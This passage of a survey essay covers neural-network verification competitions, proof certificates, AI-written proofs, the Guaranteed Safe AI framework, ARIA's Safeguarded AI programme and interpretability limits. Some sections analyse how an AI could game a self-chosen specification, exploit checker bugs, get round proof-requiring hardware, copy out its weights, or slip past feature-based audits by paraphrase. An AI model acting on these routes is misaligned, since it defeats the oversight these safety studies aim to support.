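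In 2026 the organizers required the input to meet the specification exactly. They then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software and sorted the answers as follows:

| Input | Output in the reference run | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limits | Violates the property | Full points, and any tool that claimed a proof gets a penalty |
| Within the limits | Violates it only if one allows an error of 0.0001 | Full points, but no penalty for a rival's proof |
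| Outside the limits, or output off by more than 0.0001 | – | Penalty of 150 points |

The benchmark built from 3-SAT formulas shows why the middle row is needed. Its networks have a second output that must be exactly 0, which happens only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. With the encoding described earlier, an input of 0.99995 instead of 1 raises that output to 0.00005, which is within the tolerance. If ten inputs are off by that much, the output is 0.0005 and the tool gets a penalty. This may be why all 14 of the penalties given to SuperSimple, the deliberately basic baseline, were on this benchmark.

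The organizers acknowledge that the new rule is a compromise. Their reference run also rounds numbers, so a counterexample very close to the limit can be valid on one machine and invalid on another.

### Wrong answers and hidden counterexamples

Eight of the thirteen tools received penalties in the regular track in 2026:

| Tool | Penalties | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, mostly the text classifiers |
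| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on the text classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on the text classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 3-SAT formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on slanted digits, 3 on the aircraft networks |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | 3-SAT formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These totals combine false proofs with a much less dangerous error, missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer, David Shriver, attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Agate may have correctly found that hundreds of properties were false but failed to supply valid counterexamples. The same could be true of NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on the text classifiers, so its total of 94 doesn't necessarily mean 94 false proofs.

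Having few penalties is also weak evidence that a verifier is sound. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as unsound. Yet the organizers credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and penalized it only twice. On the image generators, it got credit for one more proof than α,β-CROWN. Many of its guesses are right, and a wrong guess is penalized only if a rival finds a counterexample.

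The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench to expose errors of this kind. The team built artificial problems for two image-sized networks and, in some of the problems, hid counterexamples that standard attacks would be unlikely to find. A verifier that wrongly excludes part of the input region may mark a property as proved even though the designers know it is false.

The counterexamples were well hidden. SuperSimple's attack found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner across the regular track, but none here. PyRAT found 7, NeuralSAT 13, Vibecheck 39 and α,β-CROWN 45. Five tools each got credit for 14 proofs. α,β-CROWN answered all 60 instances but lost first place on its own team's benchmark because of its one penalty.

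Under the 2026 rules, a false proof on SoundnessBench still led to a penalty only if another tool found the hidden counterexample. The organizers are considering using known answers as the ground truth in future. ACT's developers test soundness by having the tool run the network on sample inputs and check that the results lie within its computed bounds. Such tests can reveal bugs but cannot rule them out, and ACT still got ten penalties.

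### Certificates for "no counterexample exists"

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verifier can make its proofs checkable too by outputting a certificate, a record detailed enough for a much simpler program to confirm the result.

Take the network from the section on exact verification, where $y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The property is $y \le 2.5$. A certificate consists of the tree of splits and, for each closed branch, a list of multipliers for the inequalities that contradict a counterexample:

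| Branch | Inequalities and multipliers | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | the upper line for the second neuron (1), $x_1 \le 1$ (½), $-x_2 \le 1$ (½) | $y \le 2$ |
| First on, second off | $x_1 \le 1$ (1), $x_2 \le 1$ (1) | $y \le 2$ |
| Both on | $x_1 \le 1$ (2) | $y \le 2$ |

The checker then does the following:

1. It confirms that every split has both an "on" and an "off" branch, so that the tree covers all cases.
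2. It confirms that no multiplier is negative, since a negative one would reverse an inequality.
3. In each branch, it multiplies the inequalities by their multipliers, adds them up, and compares the resulting limit with the 2.5 that a counterexample would need.
4. It checks any limits that the branch relies on. The upper line in the first branch assumes that $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −2 and 2, which follows from the input ranges.

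By Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints in a branch have no solution. The checker can test these multipliers without repeating the verifier's search, so it can use the exact fractions that were too slow for Reluplex. For a verifier like α,β-CROWN, the tuned slopes and multipliers could serve as the certificate, since any permitted values give a valid bound in exact arithmetic.

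The certificate grows with the number of branches. β-CROWN examined an average of about 208,000 branches per property on one small classifier of colour photographs. If half of them were final branches and each needed a thousand multipliers of 8 bytes, the certificate would be more than 800 megabytes. This is a rough illustration, and a verifier could save space by storing fewer numbers or merging branches. But it suggests that certificates will be hardest to store and check for the properties that require the most splitting.

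Ladner and colleagues say that requiring proofs from the competition's entrants is a longer-term goal. They cite three papers on producing them, from 2022, 2025 and 2026. Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex, co-wrote the first two, and the developers of NeuralSAT co-wrote the third. In 2026, the organizers still required evidence only for counterexamples. If entrants had to supply proofs, users would have to trust only one small checker instead of each large verifier, and the checker could itself have a machine-checked proof. The difference between the network in exact arithmetic and the network with rounding would remain.

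### Joining a network's proof to a program's proof

Most networks are part of a larger program, and the property that matters is usually about the whole system. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues give the example of a car that has to stay on a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The wind can change by at most 1 unit per time step, and the car's position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. A small neural network takes the current and previous sensor readings, $s$ and $r$, and returns a change in sideways velocity, $c$.

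The proof that the car never leaves the road requires just one fact about the network. Whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

$$|c + 2s - r| < 1.25$$

Here $2s - r$ is roughly where the car would be next if it kept moving as before, so the network has to cancel most of that movement. From the equations of motion in Daggitt's slides, one can work out the next position exactly:

$$p_{\text{next}} = (c + 2s - r) - 2e_s + e_r + \delta$$

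where $e_s$ and $e_r$ are the errors in the two readings and δ is the change in the wind. The bracket is less than 1.25 in size, the sensor errors contribute at most 0.75 and the wind at most 1. The total is below 3, so the car is still on the road and its next reading is again within 3.25. The argument can be repeated at every step, however long the drive lasts.

A proof assistant handles this argument well but the network badly. Daggitt and colleagues report that the largest network anyone has verified purely inside a proof assistant has a few hundred neurons. They add that just writing a network down can crash the proof assistant, and that a specification for a network with image inputs may contain millions of variables and constraints. Proof assistants also lack connections to training libraries and to the specialized chips that run trained networks.

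Specialized verifiers can handle the network, but their questions are hard for people to read. The car's network takes inputs scaled to between 0 and 1, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625, and half of the property turns into a search for inputs with

$$16x_0 - 8x_1 + y_0 \le 2.75$$

A reader could not easily tell that this formula is about a car on a road. Daggitt and colleagues call the difficulty of connecting the two kinds of proof the embedding gap. A mistake in the translation could leave two correct proofs that do not fit together.

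Their tool, Vehicle, lets the user write the property once, in metres. It then generates a loss function for training, queries for a verifier and a statement for a proof assistant. By 2026, it could export to the proof assistants Rocq, Isabelle, Agda and Imandra, and Daggitt listed a drone controller and a drug-delivery system among its applications. The proof assistant relies on the external verifier's result without checking it, so the trusted base includes both that verifier and Vehicle's compiler. The network stays in a separate file, and the proof has to become invalid if that file changes. Daggitt names this as one of the main challenges.

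Vehicle now writes its queries in VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of the competition's specification language. The old version had no precise syntax, so each team wrote its own software to read it, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. The new version has a formal grammar, checks that the parts of a specification fit together, and comes with ready-made software to read it. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track was available in the new format in 2026, though tools fell back on the old format when they could not read something in the new one.

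The new format can also express new kinds of properties, such as those that compare two runs of the same network. One benchmark available only in that format tests whether the aircraft networks are monotonic. Four tools refuted all 50 of its properties.

### AI-written proofs of ordinary software

When Critch and Krueger wrote ARCHES in 2020, the main obstacle to verified software was the expert labour that each proof required. Language models have since greatly reduced that labour. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for a single verification project. Keles also mentions a proof of "crash freeness" by Anthropic and the startup Theorem, apparently as part of the same project, and work by Google DeepMind on the encrypted messaging software Signal. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally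 verified software" perhaps a thousandfold.

Anthropic and Theorem's proof is about compiled programs instead of source code, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate it. This continues the idea behind CakeML by a different route. Keles points out that people still have to trust the models of the processor and of how Linux runs a program, and he considers this trusted base huge.

When a reliable checker accepts a billion-line proof, people can skip the proof but still need to read the theorem. A proof that a messaging program never crashes is useful, but the program can still send a message to the wrong person. Keles argues that readers could once assume the theorems about a verified compiler or operating-system kernel were meaningful, because experts had spent years on the proofs and others had reviewed them. Even those systems had bugs, and the assumption is no longer safe when a model can produce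 both theorems and proofs in large numbers. He therefore wants every claim of verification to list what was proved and what the proof assumes, and he credits both Anthropic and DeepMind with stating the limits of their proofs.

A proof about code that an AI wrote covers only the code, not the AI. Suppose a language model writes a sorting program and a proof that the program's output is always in order. The model's weights appear nowhere in the theorem. The theorem would still be true if the model had written the program by luck or had meant to cause harm, and it does not cover the next program the model writes or anything else the model does.

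This independence lets people accept work from a system they don't trust, but the proof guarantees only what the theorem states. For example, a program that always returns an empty list also has output that is "always in order". A model that chooses its own specification could satisfy it with a program like this, by mistake or on purpose. It might also exploit a bug in the checker, which Keles notes people already discuss as a possibility when new proofs in Lean appear.

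AI-written proofs could still help with neural networks indirectly. Proving an entire verifier such as Vibecheck correct would be a large task, but a certificate checker would be much easier to verify because it only has to multiply, add and compare numbers.

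## Guaranteed safe AI: world model, specification and verifier

A small, trusted checker can judge software that an untrusted AI has written. In principle it could also judge other things an AI produces, such as a treatment plan or a set of commands for a power station. But their safety depends on their effects, so the checker would also need a mathematical description of the part of the world they affect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposed a family of methods built on this idea. David Dalrymple worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government. His sixteen co-authors included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex.

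The guaranteed safe AI framework has three components. A world model predicts how the AI's outputs will affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the AI or its output meets the specification if the world model is right, and outsiders can audit this guarantee.

The proofs about networks in earlier sections cover inputs and outputs. A typical guarantee in this framework covers effects, and in simplified notation it reads

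$$P_M(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M}$$

where π is the AI's plan, δ is the risk that society accepts, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of world models that nobody can rule out. Dalrymple and colleagues want δ and the definition of harm to come from public deliberation if possible. They also require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of overstating the danger where that is feasible.

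### The graded levels

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
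| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Test templates with random content |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they follow from physical laws | Logic at the top, with neural networks to recognize some human concepts | Automated attacks that use only outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI writes and humans audit | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
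| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | A search like level 6 that starts where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7 with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read |

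The three scales are independent, so level 4 on one does not correspond to level 4 on another. For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above. They say level 9 is enough with a formal proof, since people only need to understand the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

A proof by α,β-CROWN that small changes to a photograph cannot alter its classification would reach level 9 for the verifier and level 3 for the specification. It needs no world model because it concerns only the network's behavior. The framework therefore requires the most progress on the world model and the specification, which network verification has mostly not addressed.

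Dalrymple and colleagues seem generous in placing hand-built models, such as those engineers use for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. Few such models come with a proof that they follow from the laws of physics, so level 3 would fit most of them better.

### From a DNA sequence to a certificate

Dalrymple and colleagues list eight possible applications, from translating computer code to stabilizing the climate. Each is a sketch of a few lines. One concerns laboratories that make DNA to order, where an AI would have to show that the risk from a given sequence is below a conservative limit. With invented numbers, such a check could run as follows:

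1. A scientist asks an AI for a gene that produces a plastic-digesting enzyme, and the AI proposes a sequence.
2. Biologists have three rival models of how sequences cause disease. The first model lists three ways in which a sequence could do harm: as part of a virus, as a toxin, or by altering human cells. The verifier proves that the probabilities are at most 4, 3 and 3 in 100 million, so the total is at most 1 in 10 million.
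3. The verifier does the same with the other two models.
4. It compares the results with the specification, which allows a risk of at most 10 in 10 million.

| World model | Limit for the first sequence | Limit for the revised sequence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| B | 3 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million |
| C | 20 in 10 million | 6 in 10 million |

Whether the first sequence passes depends on the kind of uncertainty. Under Bayesian uncertainty, biologists can justify a probability for each of the three models. If these are 60%, 30% and 10%, the average limit is 3.5 in 10 million, and the sequence passes. Under what economists call Knightian uncertainty, nobody can justify such probabilities, so the limit has to hold in every model, and the sequence fails because of model C.

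The AI then changes the part of the sequence that caused the failure under model C, and the revised sequence meets the specification under all three models. The verifier writes a certificate that contains the sequence, the three models, the specification and the derivation of each limit. A small program checks the derivations, and the DNA synthesizer accepts only sequences with a valid certificate.

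The limit of 1 in 10 million in step 2 assumes that there are only three ways to do harm. If there is a fourth that no biologist has thought of, the sequence can be dangerous even when every line of the certificate is correct.

### Judging the plan instead of the weights

No step in the example uses the AI's weights. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that their approach does not depend on how developers produced the AI or whether anyone can interpret it. This avoids the obstacle that has limited complete proofs to small transformers. A verifier that checks one proposed plan doesn't need to bound a language model's behaviour on every possible prompt, and the check takes the same work regardless of the model's size.

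In exchange, every output has to pass the check. In the DNA example, the AI might also send the scientist a message explaining how to modify the gene after delivery. The certificate covers the sequence but not the message, whose effects depend on what the scientist does with it. The approach therefore suits systems with a narrow output, such as a sequence or a schedule, much better than it suits a chatbot.

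Checking each output is also impractical when a machine has to act within milliseconds. An engineer would instead have to prove in advance that the controller is safe in every situation it may meet. If the controller is a neural network, that proof still requires a network verifier, as in the competition's benchmarks on drones and cars.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want to monitor the system while it runs, to detect when the world stops matching the model. Switching the AI off may not be safe, for example in a moving car, so a simpler backup controller has to take over and stop the car.

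"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also discusses an alternative that needs no separate world model, in which researchers turn the AI's behaviour into a program they can read and prove that program safe. The paper says this may be easier where a good world model is out of reach, but may also be harder, because a skilled policy can be more complex than its environment. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, but nobody can write down everything a strong chess program has learned. The paper treats which approach is easier in a given field as an empirical question.

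An AI would have to write most of the proofs, and the plan for training one is fairly concrete. Language models would translate mathematical texts into formal statements, and a second system would try to prove them. Each success would provide training data for both. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this AI would pose little danger because it would learn only mathematics and computer science and would interact only with a proof checker. This isolation is much harder to maintain for the world model and the specification, because an AI that helps to write a model of human disease, for example, has to know about human disease.

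### What the framework adds to ARCHES

Critch and Krueger compared AI safety to bridge building, and Dalrymple and colleagues add figures to the comparison. They report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while the later failure rate was below 0.4% per decade, and they credit the improvement to deeper theoretical understanding. The world model is meant to supply a theory that connects an AI's outputs to their consequences, which the comparison lacked in ARCHES. It would also make assumptions explicit, which Critch and Krueger valued in formal arguments, so that a regulator could dispute each one.

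Critch and Krueger wanted to hide some specifications from developers, so that nobody could build a system that meets every requirement as written but fails in other ways. But Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to be public, because citizens need to see the rules to influence them. They also hope that rival countries could check each other's certificates despite having little mutual trust, as rivals did with some nuclear treaties.

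Publication makes the overfitting problem worse in one respect, because the AI itself now searches for plans that the verifier will accept, and it can search much harder than a human developer. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which they call Goodhart's law, and conclude that specifications may have to be very accurate. They also require specifications that a system can satisfy completely. An AI told to "keep the risk below one in a million" has no reason to keep optimizing once it has met the limit, unlike one told to "make the risk as small as possible".

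The framework also offers a way to avoid a risk raised in ARCHES, that detailed models of human thinking could help an AI deceive people. A world model can describe a person as a set of possible behaviours, without predicting which one will occur, and the verifier then has to prove safety for all of them. But a larger set makes safety harder to prove. If the model allows a pedestrian to do anything, including jumping in front of a car at the last moment, a self-driving car can be proved safe only if it stays parked.

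### The stronger claim of 2023

Two of the co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had gone further a year earlier in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They argued that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible, so people should run powerful AI only on hardware that requires a proof of safety before it executes a program.

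Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it with drones. The design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each work only if given a proof. The proofs would first cover simple components, such as sensors and memory chips, and then larger systems.

The 2024 framework is more cautious and accepts bounds on probability as well as absolute proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues say it may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees, and they recommend a portfolio that includes testing and interpretability. They expect partial successes, such as secure remote off-switches, to be useful even if the most ambitious plans fail.

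The logic of Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 argument is sound, but a theorem makes something impossible only under its assumptions. A very capable AI would look for a way to make an assumption false. It might persuade a technician to disable a sensor, or find someone with ordinary hardware that runs code without requiring a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro called for global hardware standards to prevent the latter, so their guarantee also depends on international politics.

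### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics object that a proof applies to symbols, so it can establish only what happens in a model. When engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally checked a digital design that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, they could rule out errors in its logic, but not a broken transistor or an unexpected gust of wind. Despite enormous investment in self-driving cars, no manufacturer sells one with a proof that it will not crash.

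Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. They point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a plan has a proof of safety over $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The plan is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

With ε = 0.001, this is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a short period and then verifying it again. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which is hard when an AI chooses the plan. A model that is right in 999 of 1,000 ordinary situations may be wrong in most of the situations an optimizer seeks out, because a plan that exploits the model's errors can look better than any plan that doesn't.

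Their next reply is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This seems to me the weakest of the three replies. A dangerous AI might keep its model in billions of weights that nobody can audit. The AI also needs to predict the results of just one harmful plan, whereas a verifier needs a limit that holds for every plan it approves.

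Finally, they note that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down. This is correct and a good reason to build world models, but it doesn't make the resulting guarantee strong. Some critics would accept formal models as a source of rough estimates, as engineers already use them for buildings, so part of the disagreement is about whether the word "guarantee" is justified.

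### Harms that resist definition

Suppose the specification is that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, so a full definition would need an extremely detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues raise both problems. They also explain that learning the specification from human behaviour is difficult because even unlimited data usually fit many different sets of preferences.

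They suggest defining safety for the whole system when correct behavior is hard to define for its parts. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit a pedestrian" has a clear meaning in a model with positions and speeds. This helps more with physical accidents than with deception or manipulation, which are themselves hard to define.

They also expect AI to propose specifications, criticize them and find cases in which two versions differ. The evidence so far is discouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents, found that translations from ordinary language into formal rules usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. For example, a company might want an agent to delete a customer's data only with that customer's approval. A faulty translation might require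 approval without checking that it came from that customer. The verifier could then prove that the agent obeys the faulty rule, making the company more confident than it should be.

It is easier to specify limits on the computers around an AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes verified network equipment that could prevent an AI agent from sending out more than a set amount of data. If the limit were 1 gigabyte a day, an AI with 1 terabyte of weights would need about 1,000 days to copy itself through that connection. This specification is a single number and bears directly on loss of control. The agenda also proposes verified records of what agents have done, with guarantees that nobody has removed or altered an entry. Rules like these seem the most promising way to write specifications that matter for safety, because they need no definition of harm.

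### Biology and physical attacks

In the DNA example, the world model has to predict whether a new sequence will hurt people. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He points out that scientists do not know what much of human RNA does. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A person has trillions of more complicated cells, and a disease can take years to develop.

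Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. Even a perfect theory of physics, they write, could not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to measure. They propose inferring those facts from data and allowing generously for uncertainty. In biology, the allowance might have to be so large that the verifier rejects almost every useful sequence.

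A narrower specification avoids most of the biology. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. The verifier then has to compare sequences with a list, which computers do well. This would stop someone from ordering smallpox but not a new virus, and new viruses are the greater worry if AI becomes good at designing them.

Hardware has a similar problem, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips that the proofs did not describe. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. Proving that it will always do so requires a model of every kind of tampering, so the proposal reduces the number of untested assumptions but does not remove them all.

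### The cost of accepting only proved plans

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that developers tend to skip expensive safety measures. They hope that most of the expense of their approach would come at the start. Once researchers have good specifications and verification methods, each new AI would cost less to check, whereas thorough testing has to be repeated for every system.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified software, but he doubts that this can replace work on the safety of general AI. One of his reasons is that a company that restricts its AI to writing verified tools will lose customers to a rival whose general assistant can do more.

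Blocking unsafe actions can also leave a task unfinished. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which a monitor stopped most of the individually unsafe actions of agents carrying out transactions, but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely. Suppose an agent cancels a traveller's old ticket and then tries to pay for a new one without permission. A monitor that stops the payment leaves the traveller without a ticket. A verifier that checked the whole plan beforehand could avoid this, but it would need a model of everything that might happen while the agent carried it out.

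Omohundro, in an online reply to a critical video, argues that these objections don't make formal proof less important. He blames insecure infrastructure on engineers who chose "sloppy" design over mathematics, and expects AI that is good at mathematics to make verified software and hardware common. Automating proofs does answer the complaint that they take too much labour, but it doesn't help with biology, where we lack the necessary knowledge of the world.

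### ARIA's change of course

The largest practical test of the framework is ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. Its original thesis, from early 2024, set out to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped that this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that lets through only what it can verify. The programme had three technical areas:

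- Scaffolding would provide the languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs.
- Machine learning would train specialized AI systems to use those tools.
- Applications would try the results on real problems.

Dalrymple later stopped the selection of a team for the second phase of the machine-learning area, shortly before applications were due to close. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), he explained that the leading AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, and when a colleague asked why they shouldn't stop at once, he agreed.

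This change was easy because the framework doesn't depend on where an AI comes from. If the check works without anyone having to trust the AI, a company's general model can replace one that ARIA trains itself. Dalrymple also expected companies to use the tools to train their models, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests.

By May 2026, Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, had become the programme's director. That month she published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which moves the £18 million for machine learning to the tools. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and later ones may include energy, transport and medical devices. Ammann's second reason for the change, unrelated to the speed of AI, is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, for example by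 securing the software that infrastructure depends on.

This makes the last of the four hopes in ARCHES, that proofs would count in decisions about deployment, look less likely to be fulfilled. The people who were trying hardest to make proofs a requirement now consider that less realistic than developing better tools.

The tools are still ambitious. Ammann wants a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. A specification in this language could, for example, limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. A shared database would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, so that many AI agents could build on each other's results. For systems too complex for an ordinary proof, an AI would search for a neural certificate, such as a learned Lyapunov function, and a small checker would test it.

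Ammann expects people to spend their time on the specifications and assumptions, because they must still trust these once a machine checks everything else. Part of the money therefore goes to software that shows reviewers hidden assumptions and surprising cases, and to research on how people with conflicting interests can agree on acceptable risks. She says it is an open question how much unreliable AI can help with this work.

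### What existed by late 2026

Ammann's main evidence that formal methods can protect real systems comes from HACMS, an earlier programme at the American defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. The new thesis sets out what ARIA wants to demonstrate before its own programme ends in late 2027, and does not describe a finished application.

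One of the projects it funds is Keystone, which researchers from Imperial College London, the Swiss university EPFL and other institutions had recently begun. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the team wants to prove that the software that runs language models for users is correct. The specification is unusually clear, because the weights and the preceding text determine exactly what a transformer should compute. A proof would rule out bugs that corrupt the answers or, depending on the properties chosen, leak data between users. It would not show that the answers are harmless, because it would only compare the software with the model's own behaviour.

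Dalrymple's favourite example in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. Other teams were working on similar targets. Working with the company Math, Inc., Galois' *High Voltage* set out to use AI to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, software that encrypts internet connections. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified Signal's messaging protocol in half a day for less than $500, after an earlier effort had taken three specialists five months. The same article quotes a warning from June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, that specifications written by AI can give developers a false sense of security.

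The existing technique most similar to a gatekeeper is run-time monitoring, in which a program checks each action of an AI agent before it takes effect. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that, of the approaches it reviewed, only this one has demonstrably been used by companies in production. The guarantees from monitoring cover only one or a few steps ahead. No approach in the review combines soundness, completeness, scalability, faithfulness to the intended meaning and compatibility with useful work.

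## Why interpretability and calibration reached large models and proofs did not

Critch and Krueger listed five research directions for helping a person understand an AI system, and researchers have since applied three of them to large commercial language models. They explained parts of the models' computations (Direction 1), measured whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy (Direction 2), and used the models to help people judge difficult questions (Direction 4). Researchers have certified a whole language model over a region of inputs (Direction 3) only in the case of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, and even those certificates relied on a safety multiplier instead of a sound bound. But none of the work on large models came with a guarantee, so the difference in progress partly reflects different standards of success.

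### Results on commercial models

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to reproduce the model's internal activations using a much larger set of units, with a penalty that keeps almost all of the units at zero at any moment. Each unit, called a feature, then tends to respond to one recognizable subject. Another language model reads the passages that activate the feature and writes a label for it.

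*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, one of which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Holding that feature at a high value made the model generate claims that it was the bridge, so the feature influenced the model's behaviour and did not just accompany it. The autoencoders left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

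*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to follow a computation from feature to feature. The method replaces parts of the model with transcoders, sparse networks trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers reported that the resulting diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

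Calibration is easier to measure because it only requires questions with known answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size, up to models of 52 billion parameters. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) showed that the training that turned the model into an assistant made calibration worse, raising the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a set of exam questions from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

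Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied AI-assisted deliberation by having two language models argue for opposite answers to a question about a text that the judge could not read. They report in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate.

Models of bounded rationality (Direction 5) advanced least. ARCHES built on logical induction, a theory of a reasoner whose beliefs come to obey the laws of probability as it computes longer. Critch and Krueger pointed out that the theory set no upper limit on what a reasoner could do and gave no useful estimate of how much computation a task would need. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) extended this line of work from beliefs to decisions, but their results also concern the long run. Developers still rely mainly on testing to find out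 which tasks are too hard for a model.

### Features that change with a synonym

Interpretability could help with safety if an auditor could read a model's features and block dangerous requests. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example in which the strongest features of a sentence describe cultivating a pathogen. After a small paraphrase, the strongest features describe workplace culture, so the auditor would let the request through.

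The study measured how common such changes are in five families of open models. For each layer, it compared the 20 strongest features before and after a paraphrase, and divided the number of features in both lists by the number in either. A score of 1 means that the lists are the same. A score of 0.37 means that they share about 11 of their 20 features, and a score of 0.13 means fewer than 5. These are averages over the layers:

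| Model | Replacement network | One word replaced by a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 1.5B | sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Some of the change comes from the models rather than the autoencoders. GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21% of the one-word substitutions. But the study also cites other reasons not to trust feature labels without checking them. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can get labels that score about as well as those for trained networks, and two autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn different features.

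The progress on calibration also falls short of what Critch and Krueger hoped for in ARCHES, which was that a developer could get a calibrated probability, before deployment, that a new system was aligned or that it was not prepotent. Answers to exam questions can be checked against an answer key, but nobody has a record of past systems, labelled as aligned or misaligned, for checking these predictions. The predictions also need the same precise definition of alignment that a proof would need. Critch and Krueger added that calibrated safety reports might be harder to produce for a system that could plan to deceive its assessors.

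### From an explanation to a proof

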